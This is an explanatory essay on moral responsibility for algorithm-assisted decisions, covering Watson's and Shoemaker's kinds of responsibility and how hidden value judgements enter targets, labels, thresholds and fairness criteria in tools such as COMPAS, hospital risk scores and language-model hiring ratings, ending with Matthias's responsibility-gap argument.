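# Who made the decision? Attributability, accountability and hidden value judgements in automated decisions

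## Three kinds of responsibility for a decision

In moral philosophy, calling someone responsible for a decision can mean that the decision was truly theirs, that others may ask them to justify it, or that they may fairly be blamed or praised for it. Usually one person is responsible in all three senses, but the responsibility can also be split between people, even when no computer is involved. Suppose a loan officer at a bank turns down a family because he distrusts the self-employed. The family complains, and the officer's manager signs the apology and takes the reprimand from head office. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, uses a manager like this to show that the right person to blame is sometimes not the person who made the decision. The manager may be the right person to blame, but the decision was not hers, because she never saw the file and might well have approved the loan.

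The difference now matters in practice because people in medicine, hiring and the courts make many decisions after software has ranked the options, scored the person concerned or suggested what to do. Most philosophers who write about such software have asked whom to blame when it goes wrong. Zeiser and a few others also ask whether the resulting decision still belongs to the person who made it. The vocabulary for both questions comes from an older dispute about character and blame.

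### Watson's two faces of responsibility

The philosopher Gary Watson drew the central distinction in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). He was replying to Susan Wolf, who had attacked theories on which people are responsible for exactly those actions that flow from their "real self", meaning their values or deepest commitments. According to Shoemaker's *Responsibility* (2020), Wolf objected that such theories make criticising a person too much like criticising a car's bent axle for the noise the car makes. The bent axle explains the noise, but no one thinks worse of it in the way they think worse of a liar.

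Wolf illustrated the complaint with a story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells. A sadistic dictator raises his son, JoJo, to be one too. JoJo imprisons and tortures his subjects, wants to do so, and is glad to be the sort of man who wants to. His actions express his real self as fully as anyone's do. But his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong, and Wolf thought it might be unfair to hold him responsible for them.

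Watson answered that Wolf had found two kinds of responsibility and mistaken one for a shallow version of the other. He called them attributability and accountability.

An action is attributable to someone, in Watson's sense, when it expresses her own values and commitments. Carlsson's *Shame and Attributability* describes Watson's example of a colleague who fails to return a book. Someone who calls this shoddy is criticising the colleague as a person who cares little about certain standards, and the criticism stands even if nobody gets angry or imposes a penalty. The axle can't be criticised in this way, because it has no standards to care about. Watson describes the tie between a person's values and her conduct as "not (just) causal but executive and expressive" (quoted in The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108*, 2008).

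The idea also applies to decisions, which can show something about the person who makes them. In Zeiser's examples, a lenient judge gives lenient sentences and a careful doctor makes cautious diagnoses. Zeiser narrows Watson's broad talk of character to value judgements, which are judgements about what matters and how much, rather than about what is the case. It is a fact that an applicant missed two payments last year, but a loan officer who decides that those should outweigh ten years of punctual payments is making a value judgement, and his decision reveals a little of what he cares about.

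Accountability is being a fair target of blame, praise or sanctions for what one did. When people hold someone to account, they make a demand of her and are ready to treat her badly if she fails to meet it. Watson argued that this raises a question of fairness that criticism alone does not, because sanctions are unfair to anyone who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them. Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, describes two ways of having that opportunity. A person may be able to meet the standard, or she may have been able to avoid being subject to it, like a doctor who lacks the skill to treat her patients but took the job knowing what it required. The bank manager seems rather like this doctor. She could not have stopped a refusal she knew nothing about, but she accepted a post whose holder takes the blame for what the staff do.

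Whether it is fair to hold someone accountable also depends on what they knew. Levy points out that walkers crush blades of grass with every step, but nobody would say they control the grass, because they don't know what they are doing to it. In a more serious case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect. She may be blameless even though she caused it. Knowledge and control are therefore the usual conditions of accountability, and much of the argument about algorithms is about whether anyone meets them.

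Attributability requires much less. On the views Levy describes, an action can be mine even if I had no control over how I acquired the attitude it expresses. Lack of control matters only when it shows that the attitude was not really mine, as with hypnosis or manipulation by a neuroscientist.

Carlsson finds a weakness in Watson's reason for the difference. Blaming the dead, or silently blaming the living, does them no harm, so if the control condition exists to protect people from harm, it is unclear why it should apply to blame that nobody expresses. Carlsson starts from guilt instead. A blameworthy person deserves to feel guilty, guilt is inherently painful, and no one deserves to suffer for what was outside their control. This seems a better basis for private morality. The problem is less pressing inside organisations, where accountability mostly takes the form of reprimands, dismissals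 and damages, which are sanctions under any theory.

### Answerability

The philosopher David Shoemaker proposed a third kind of responsibility, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). A person is answerable for something if it is appropriate to ask her to explain and justify it. It makes sense to ask someone to justify her political views or her treatment of a customer, but not her height, which does not depend on her judgement.

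Shoemaker states the demand as the question "Why did you do that (instead of this)?" A loan officer who lists the facts that counted against an applicant has answered only part of this question. He also has to say why he refused the loan instead of offering a smaller one or asking for a guarantor. Talbert (2016), in a review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that on this account a person is answerable only if she can see the considerations that favoured the alternative as reasons.

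Being open to a demand for justification is different from being able to meet it. Zeiser defines answerability as an ability, and gives the example of a person who relied on an opaque AI system and therefore cannot justify her decision satisfactorily, but may still deserve blame for negligence. On the definition above, she is still answerable. Similarly, a patient may properly ask his doctor why she chose one treatment over another, and if she can only say that the computer recommended it, she has failed to answer his question.

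Shoemaker's full theory links each kind of responsibility to something people care about in one another and to a pair of emotions. Attributability concerns a person's character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of her judgement, and the fitting responses are pride and regret. Accountability concerns her regard for others, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger. Shoemaker built the theory to explain mixed reactions to people with certain disorders. Disdain is a fitting response to psychopaths' cruelty, for instance, but Shoemaker thinks their empathy is too impaired for them to be fitting targets of the kind of anger through which people demand acknowledgement.

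Philosophers disagree about how the three kinds relate. Watson holds that accountability presupposes attributability, because it is unfair to blame someone for conduct that was not her own. Shoemaker holds that none of the three requires any other. In a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Watson later had doubts too, though milder ones. In 2019 he apologised for the word "faces", which he thought had misled people, and explained that he had wanted to distinguish kinds of response and appraisal.

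### Where the kinds come apart

The best-known case of attributability without full accountability is that of Robert Alton Harris. In 1978 he and his brother kidnapped two teenage boys in San Diego to get a car for a bank robbery. Harris promised the boys they would not be hurt, then shot them both dead, laughed about it and ate the boys' lunch. Agule's *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers* describes both the crime and Harris's childhood. His father beat him with a cane and threatened to shoot him, loading a gun and telling him to run. His mother abandoned him when he was 14, and he spent most of his early teens in youth facilities and prisons.

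The cruelty of the killings was Harris's own. He planned, taunted, and tried not to get caught, which suggests that he knew how others would see it. Watson still felt "ambivalence" about the case, and the two faces of responsibility give him a way to explain it. Harris's history doesn't make the cruelty less attributable to him, but it raises doubt about whether it is fair to blame someone whose "squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop a respect for the standards", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Watson on such wrongdoers.

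Not everyone accepts the explanation. T. M. Scanlon and others hold that attributability is enough for blame, so a bad childhood does not excuse a man who places no value on other people's lives. Levy objects that a person can be bad without being blameworthy. Agule suspects that the unease has little to do with responsibility and comes from a conflict between two feelings, since Harris is plausibly to blame but sympathy for him is also fitting. The case does not settle which of them is right. They all accept that the cruelty was Harris's, but disagree about what may fairly follow from that.

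Shoemaker points to actions done on a whim as examples of the reverse, accountability without attributability. Imagine a considerate woman who, on an impulse she has never had before and never has again, lets the air out of a stranger's bicycle tyres. The stranger's anger is fair, because she knew what she was doing, could have walked past, and for that moment showed no regard for him. But anyone who inferred her values from the incident would get them wrong. Talbert attributes to Shoemaker the general point that a whim may reveal a lack of regard without revealing anything about character. Watson would have to reply either that the whim does express some small carelessness of hers, or that she is not fully accountable for it, and both replies are somewhat awkward. *Responsibility and the shallow self* (Reis-Dennis, 2017) goes further than Shoemaker and argues that blame can be justified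 even when an action discloses nothing significant about the agent's character, judgements or will.

The bank manager is harder to classify than she first seemed. On Watson's view, she can be accountable only for something attributable to her, such as the way she trained the loan officer. Shoemaker's view requires that she showed poor regard, and she may not have. Her position at the bank is probably what makes her the right person to reprimand. Zeiser notes that scholars of public administration commonly define accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can demand a justification and perhaps impose sanctions. An institution can set up that relation in advance by naming the person who will have to appear before the forum, but it cannot in the same way make a decision express that person's values.

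### Attributable and traceable

Outside philosophy, "attributable" often means only that someone can trace a decision to a named person, and a signature or login is normally enough. An auditor, for example, will call a payment attributable if the log records who approved it. Watson's sense is stronger because it requires the decision to express what the person values.

A decision can be traceable to someone without expressing her values. For example, it is easy to identify the person who acts under hypnosis or the person who flipped the switch. Wolf's axle is another example, since she was accusing her opponents of offering a merely causal tie between person and deed. Watson replied that he meant something else. Conversely, an anonymous letter can express its author's contempt even if nobody finds out who wrote it.

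Even specialists use these terms differently. Levy mentions the philosopher Sarah Buss's suggestion that "accountability" should follow causation and "responsibility" should be the moral notion, which nearly reverses Watson's vocabulary. Levy adds that writers such as Watson and Scanlon could not accept this proposal because for them attributability is itself normative.

The ambiguity causes real problems when people make decisions on a computer's advice. Suppose a bank requires an officer to sign every refusal. One person concludes that each refusal is attributable to the officer because her name is on it. Another denies this because the officer merely passed on a weighing of risks that she had never seen. They may agree on every fact, including that the signature is useful because it tells the applicant whom to ask. Zeiser uses the strong sense when describing decisions that a human has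 technically made but that do not reflect that person's judgement, and speaks of an "attributability gap" where such a decision reflects significant value judgements that the person has not endorsed.

### Systems that decide and systems that advise

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who formally takes the decision. In a fully automated system, the software's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. The distinction matters legally because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

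Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which act without waiting for anyone's approval, shaped the early debate about AI and responsibility. No one attributes each turn of a driverless car's wheel to a human being. Zeiser observes that the natural question about such systems is therefore who should be accountable for what they do, and perhaps who can explain it. With decision support, a person makes the decision, so whether it was really her own becomes a serious question.

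Decision-support systems are either prescriptive or descriptive. A prescriptive system recommends a course of action, such as hiring a candidate or giving a drug. A descriptive system reports a classification, score or probability without recommending anything. For example, a program that labels a mole as potentially cancerous leaves the doctor and patient to choose between removing the mole, watching it for a while and doing nothing. COMPAS, which scores the risk that a person will reoffend, is also descriptive because it does not recommend what a judge should do with a high score.

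The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. Zeiser describes a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) that researchers trained on past treatment decisions for breast cancer patients. For a new patient, it calculates the probability that clinicians would choose each therapy. Taken literally, these probabilities describe what doctors tend to do. But the network's designers wrote that physicians could read them as "recommendation scores", and a doctor who does so is using the network as a prescriptive system.

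The same thing can happen with any score. Someone who treats the output as evidence for a fact, such as whether the mole is cancerous, still has to decide what to do about it, but treating it as a verdict leaves that decision to the system. A judge who detains every defendant above a certain number is using COMPAS prescriptively, regardless of how its makers describe it.

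## How value judgements enter an algorithm

Even a judge who treats a COMPAS score as one piece of evidence among many relies on choices its developers made long before the hearing. They decided what the score should predict, which information should go into it and what the judge would see. Some of these choices have a technically correct answer, but others depend on value judgements about what matters and how much, and the judge cannot tell from the score that anyone made them.

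Many decision-support systems are statistical models. Developers collect records of past cases with known outcomes, and a learning procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The model can then score new cases.

### The target

Developers must first choose something measurable for the model to predict. What the model's users care about, such as a patient's need for care or a candidate's ability, seldom appears in a database, so developers substitute a quantity they can measure, called a proxy target.

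For example, many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospitals use commercial software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward automatically, and for anyone above the 55th percentile the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

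The researchers could see the software's inputs, its target and what later happened to the patients, which outside investigators seldom can. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At any given score, the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients.

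The software did not use race as an input. The disparity came from its target, the patient's total medical spending. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest this is because poverty makes it harder to see a doctor, even with insurance, and because Black patients trust the health system less and may face discrimination there. The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups (at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995), but it badly understated how ill Black patients were compared with White patients.

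To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the software automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three models that differed only in their target. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. All three predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so a developer could not have chosen between them on predictive accuracy. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total costs and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions.

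Whoever chose to rank patients by spending may not have been making a value judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable, since these programmes exist partly to save money. A developer who chose spending for that reason made the value judgement that savings should help determine who gets care. But a developer who chose it because insurers keep good records, and assumed that it tracks illness equally well in everyone, made a factual mistake. The doctor who receives the score cannot tell which happened. In either case, the ranking puts some healthier patients with large bills above sicker patients with small ones, an order that only someone who cared more about the bills than the illness would defend.

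The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to change the share of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers calculate that drawing patients at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within the same bands would have raised it to 26.9%.

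### Data, labels and features

A model also inherits the judgements of whoever recorded the outcomes it learns from. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives an example from toxicology that is also relevant to software trained on medical images. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times, and their counts differ widely. At the middle dose, the original study found tumours in 20 of 50 rats. A 1980 review for the US Environmental Protection Agency found them in 27, and a 1990 review requested by the paper industry found them in 9. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted.

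This could have happened without anyone cheating. Some growths are borderline, and a pathologist has to classify them as cancerous or harmless. Counting them as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may burden industry with needless rules, while counting them as harmless may expose the public to a poison. Douglas argues that a pathologist who knows this should consider which mistake would be worse. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but here an expert could recognise the rats on higher doses from other signs of poisoning in their livers.

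A model trained on the 1990 labels would find fewer tumours in new slides than one trained on the 1980 labels. Each could score very well against its own labels, so a hospital that looked only at the reported accuracy would not discover the difference. Criminal records raise a similar difficulty because the police do not detect every crime. A model trained on arrests will partly reflect where officers chose to look.

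Developers must then choose the features, the pieces of information about each case that the model may use. Leaving out a sensitive feature may achieve little, as the hospital software showed, and can also create a new problem. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) mentions early studies of a risk assessment that US federal courts use for people under supervision. A given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in Black and White people, but different rates in men and women.

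In a case like that, developers could add sex to the inputs, but a man and a woman with otherwise identical records would then receive different scores. Or they could leave sex out and accept that the same score means a higher risk for one sex than for the other. Statistics can measure this discrepancy, but whether it is worse than treating people differently because of their sex is a moral question.

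### The cost of errors and the threshold

The learning procedure needs a measure of how bad each mistake is. A common default counts all mistakes equally, which can produce absurd results when the condition is rare. If two in every hundred moles are cancerous, a program that calls every mole harmless is right 98% of the time but useless, because it misses every cancer. Missing a cancer is worse than removing a harmless mole, and to train a better program, someone has to decide how much worse.

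The same decision fixes the threshold, the probability above which a system flags a case. Suppose a program estimates the probability *p* that a mole is cancerous, and a clinic removes the moles it flags. Flagging a mole is a mistake if it turns out to be harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost of flagging is therefore (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the mole alone is a mistake if it is cancerous, so the expected cost of not flagging is *p* × the cost of a miss. The clinic should flag the mole when not flagging has the higher expected cost:

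*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the rule

flag if *p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Whether the program should flag a mole with a 12% chance of being cancer depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and the program should flag the mole. If a miss is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and it should not. The recommendation changes when a miss is a little over 7 times as bad. Two doctors could agree about everything the photograph shows and still disagree about whether to operate, because one worries more about missed cancers.

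The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable, and it measures the harm of each kind of error against the outcome of a correct decision. A single threshold also applies the same ratio of harms to every patient. For a frail 90-year-old woman, surgery may be riskier than usual and early diagnosis less beneficial, so the ratio that suits most patients could be wrong for her.

Anyone who knows a system's threshold can calculate how bad one type of error would have to be, relative to the other, to justify it. A threshold of 50%, often the default in software, makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Those figures correspond to thresholds of about 28% and 6%, so a defendant with a 15% risk would be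 low-risk under the first and high-risk under the second. The estimates also depend on how much weight is given to harm to victims relative to harm to people whom the system wrongly treats as dangerous, which data about reoffending cannot determine.

Some organisations flag a fixed share of cases instead. With its cutoff at the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically puts forward the 3% of patients with the highest scores, however ill the others may be, and leaves doctors to pick out anyone else. If the hospital could fund more places, it could lower the cutoff without anyone changing their mind about how bad it is to overlook a sick patient.

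### COMPAS and the choice between kinds of fairness

Mistakes can also affect some groups more than others, and developers have to decide which kind of disparity to accept. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have received a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have received a low-risk score. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for everyone, since about the same share of high-scoring Black and White defendants reoffended.

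Both were right about the figures. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida and proved that when one group reoffends more often than another, a tool whose flags are equally reliable in both groups cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both, unless its predictions are perfect.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, of whom 500 in A and 300 in B will reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags will reoffend, and it fails to flag 40% of those who will.

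| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are right | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Share of reoffenders without a flag | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The false-positive rate is the share of people who will not reoffend but receive a flag anyway. It is more than twice as high in group A, even though the tool does equally well in both groups on the other two measures. Chouldechova gives the general relation, which follows from the definitions:

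false-positive rate = [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

Here *r* is the share of the group who reoffend, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend and *m* is the share of reoffenders the tool does not flag. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *r*, their false-positive rates must differ. In the Broward County data, *r* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

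A court could insist on equal false-positive rates, but only by giving up something else. If it lowered group A's rate to 17% and kept 60% of the flags correct, the tool would miss 74% of the reoffenders in group A. If it raised group B's rate to 40% and the tool still missed the same share of reoffenders, only 39% of the flags in group B would be correct. Moving the cutoff does not avoid the problem. The imbalance remained when Chouldechova raised the cutoff for "high risk" to 7 out of 10. ProPublica had used scores above 4, which its critics thought was too low.

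Someone must therefore choose which equality to give up. A developer who checks only that the flags are equally reliable has made that choice, perhaps without knowing it. The right choice probably depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who should get help, in which case a high score may be a benefit. But if a high score leads to a longer sentence, a false positive is a serious wrong to that person.

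Predicting reoffending involves trade-offs whether a human or an algorithm does it, as Skeem and Lowenkamp point out in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, a study of 67,784 Black and White people under federal supervision. A judge who goes by instinct also makes errors at some rate in each group, but nobody has tabulated them.

### The display

Finally, someone decides what the user sees. COMPAS ranks a defendant against a comparison group on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 8 puts him above about 70% of that group, but the judge cannot tell from the score alone whether his chance of reoffending is 30% or 60%.

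The wording can also bring back a threshold that the developers had left to the user. For example, a screen could describe the mole as having a "12% chance of cancer", call it "probably benign" or show a red warning, all of which are compatible with the estimate. But a red warning suggests that 12% is high enough to act on. That is reasonable for a doctor who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but not for one who considers it 4 times as bad. "Probably benign" may suggest that 12% is too low to act on.

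### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

A natural response is that developers should report probabilities and leave the value judgements to the user. In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated almost the same proposal about scientists.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that value judgements are part of scientific reasoning itself. Many people already accepted that values influence which problems scientists study, but Rudner thought this too weak because critics could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science begins. His argument starts from the premise that scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never establishes a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

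Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We should demand much better evidence about the drug, because people may die if we are wrong. He finds the same judgement in the statistician's choice of a significance level, which limits how often a test gives a false positive. The usual levels, such as 5%, are conventions, but using one still means accepting a particular risk of error.

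Carl Hempel later called this inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. How much of this risk is tolerable depends on how bad each error would be. The threshold rule for moles is a numerical version of Rudner's argument. A clinic that treats a mole as cancerous at a 5% probability of cancer but not at 4% has decided how much evidence is enough.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same evidence might be strong enough for the monkeys and too weak for the children, and the laboratory can't tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from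 active polio virus" which use matters. If it accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, it will be wrong for one of its customers. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then have to do without vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

In Jeffrey's view, the laboratory should report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet apply their own values to it. For each action, each would multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add the results, then choose the action with the larger total. The threshold rule is based on the same reasoning. A developer who follows this advice would report "12%" rather than "suspicious".

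Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 12% has accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 12%. Accepting that hypothesis, like accepting any other, requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than hypotheses about vaccines. But he listed Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He was also troubled that his account did not resemble science as people know it, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

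Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and made it more practical. Scientists run inductive risks long before they accept or reject a theory, for instance when they choose a significance level or classify a borderline slide. The regulator who reads the final report never hears about those choices and so cannot apply different values to them. Douglas adds that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, so someone is likely to act on them. Excusing scientists from considering the foreseeable results of their mistakes would exempt them from a responsibility that everyone else has.

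She also limits the role of values. They may legitimately help decide how much evidence to require, given the consequences of each error. But wanting dioxin to be safe is not evidence that it is, and a pathologist who sees fewer tumours because she hopes for fewer is doing bad science.

*On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) applies this reasoning to machine learning, with tools that predict reoffending as its main case. Biddle uses the concept of epistemic risk, which is the risk of error at any stage of producing knowledge, not only when someone accepts a hypothesis. Building a model requires people to make trade-offs that reflect values. Biddle argues that, in this respect, machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions.

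### Whether a bare probability escapes

How far Jeffrey's proposal works for software depends on what the user can undo. A doctor who thinks a clinic's 5% threshold is too low can ignore it and apply 20% to the same probabilities. Reporting a probability instead of a verdict returns that value judgement to her, which is a strong reason to prefer systems that report probabilities.

She cannot do the same with the target. The hospital software predicted spending about as accurately as Jeffrey could have wished. But a doctor who cares about illness gains nothing by raising or lowering the cutoff, because the score ranks patients by expected spending and lacks the information needed to rank them by illness. A defender of Jeffrey could fairly reply that the score would mislead nobody if it were labelled "expected spending next year". She would know from that label that she needs another measure,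 but she still wouldn't have one, and the company would still have decided what was worth predicting.

A model's output also depends on the choice of labels and features. If pathologists disagree about which growths are tumours, "12%" means a 12% chance that the people who labelled the training images would have called this one cancer. A model given only a photograph of a mole might put the chance of cancer at 12%, while a model also given the patient's age and family history puts it at 4%. Both can be reliable, in that about 12% of the moles the first model scores at 12% are cancerous, as are about 4% of those the second scores at 4%. More information is usually better, but collecting it costs money and intrudes on people's privacy, so someone has to decide how much to collect.

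Rudner's rejoinder to Jeffrey seems less convincing, because someone can think an outcome 12% likely without also accepting the hypothesis that 12% is exactly right. The rejoinder is stronger against a company that sells software. The company has to decide that its estimates are good enough to release, and a mistaken release could lead to deaths. It also has to decide whether to print "12%" or "between 4% and 25%". Given the single figure, one doctor would operate and another would wait, while the range would leave both unsure, perhaps rightly.

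Developers don't necessarily weigh values consciously when they make a technical choice. Rudner argued that a full analysis of scientists' reasoning would include a value judgement, whether or not they noticed making one, and he warned that judgements made without attention leave part of the method "scientifically out of control". But many technical choices make no practical difference, or have an answer that people with very different values would all accept. A bare probability conceals something important only if a reasonable change in values at an earlier step would have changed it enough to alter the decision. The hospital score clearly meets this condition, because a different target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group.

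### Weights that nobody chose

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make value judgements harder to find. A recruiter can paste in a CV and ask for a rating, or a patient can describe a dilemma and ask what to do, even though no developer has picked a target or a threshold for that task. Researchers have begun to infer from the answers how much weight the models implicitly give to different considerations.

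*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large European marketplace for freelance work to study how a language model rates candidates. The researchers, who work at the freelance platform Malt, built 10,800 fictitious profiles of software developers, covering every combination of a set of skills, experience levels, daily rates, reputations and other attributes. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, to rate the probability of hiring for each of the 172,800 pairs. They repeated each rating three times and averaged the results. Because the attributes varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the score.

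A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the ratings, so they worked much like a points system. Having too little experience or no previous work on the platform lowered a freelancer's rating the most. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made little difference on average, but the weight of other qualifications varied somewhat with the name.

The penalty for newcomers involves a value judgement if recruiters use the ratings to rank people, because clients may differ on whether to choose the safety of a long record or give a beginner a chance. However, Hoffmann and colleagues asked for the probability of hiring, so the ratings may partly be forecasts of what recruiters do. The researchers warn that this wording could also make the ratings reflect other factors, such as whether the freelancer would accept the job. They have not yet given the same profiles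 to human recruiters, so it is unknown whether people would penalise newcomers more or less.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looks for such weights inside the model. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as adaptability and collaboration, then strengthened or weakened them. Changing the pattern for either of these two traits significantly affected how likely the model was to recommend hiring a candidate. But for every trait examined, the patterns differed little between candidates the model had recommended and those it had not, so no single trait seems to explain the recommendations.

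*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compares physicians and language models on 50 clinical dilemmas, each checked by two physicians. It infers priorities from choices because neither doctors' nor models' choices reliably match their stated values. Physicians resolve such dilemmas differently from one another, and the leading models also differed substantially in the values their choices favoured. A hospital that replaced one model with another might therefore unintentionally change the priorities in its advice, and asking the new model to state its values would not reliably reveal the change.

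Testing thousands of artificial cases is a better way to find out how an algorithm weighs experience against promise, but a recruiter with a vacancy to fill is unlikely to do it. She may therefore follow a weighting she has never seen, which on Zeiser's view makes the decision less her own.

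## Whether anyone can fairly be blamed when an algorithm errs

Suppose the recruiter follows the model's ratings and rejects the best applicant, a newcomer whom the hidden penalty pushed down the list. The applicant has a grievance, but it is hard to say against whom, because the recruiter did not know about the penalty and no one at the company that built the model decided on it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case where it seems that someone should be responsible for the outcome but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. By "responsible" they usually mean accountable, and above all blameworthy.

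### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. He began with ordinary machines, where people seldom have trouble deciding who is responsible. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode. With more complicated machines, the operator learns from the manual what to expect. This gives her control over the machine, and she accepts responsibility by using it.

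Matthias thought that machines which learn while in use upset this arrangement. His argument has four premises:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires her to know the relevant facts and to be able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, so its makers cannot foresee or control what it will do in a particular case.
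3. Its operator cannot do so either.
4. The machine is not the sort of thing that can be responsible.

If all four are true, no one is responsible when such a machine does harm.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with the lifts in an office tower. Their software learns the building's traffic patterns, but one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the software will eventually keep overall waiting times to a minimum. But the software learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, and nobody could have predicted this one. Inspecting the program would not have helped, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that no one can read. As for the third premise, operators often have less information than the machine or cannot keep up with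 its speed.

Matthias hardly defends the fourth premise. Most later writers accept it, but *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) does not.

He doesn't think every blameless loss is a problem. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is at fault and society absorbs the loss. He worries that such cases will multiply, because he thinks people will not give up machines that can do things simpler programs cannot.

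Matthias's closest example to decision support is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made false negatives very unlikely and accepted more false positives, which can cause a healthy patient considerable expense and distress. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame for the false positives because he did his best to prevent the worse error, and adds in a footnote that the programmer was right to do so. Deciding which error is worse is the kind of value judgement that fixes a threshold, yet it plays no part in Matthias's argument.

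In another footnote, Matthias dismisses the idea that an expert should check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. That may be true of a remote clinic, but plenty of hospitals have both, and there the question that matters is whether the expert should check the diagnosis and take responsibility. The second premise also fits some decision-support systems badly. A program whose rules stay fixed after release cannot surprise anyone by learning something new, although its users may still be unable to tell how it reached a result.

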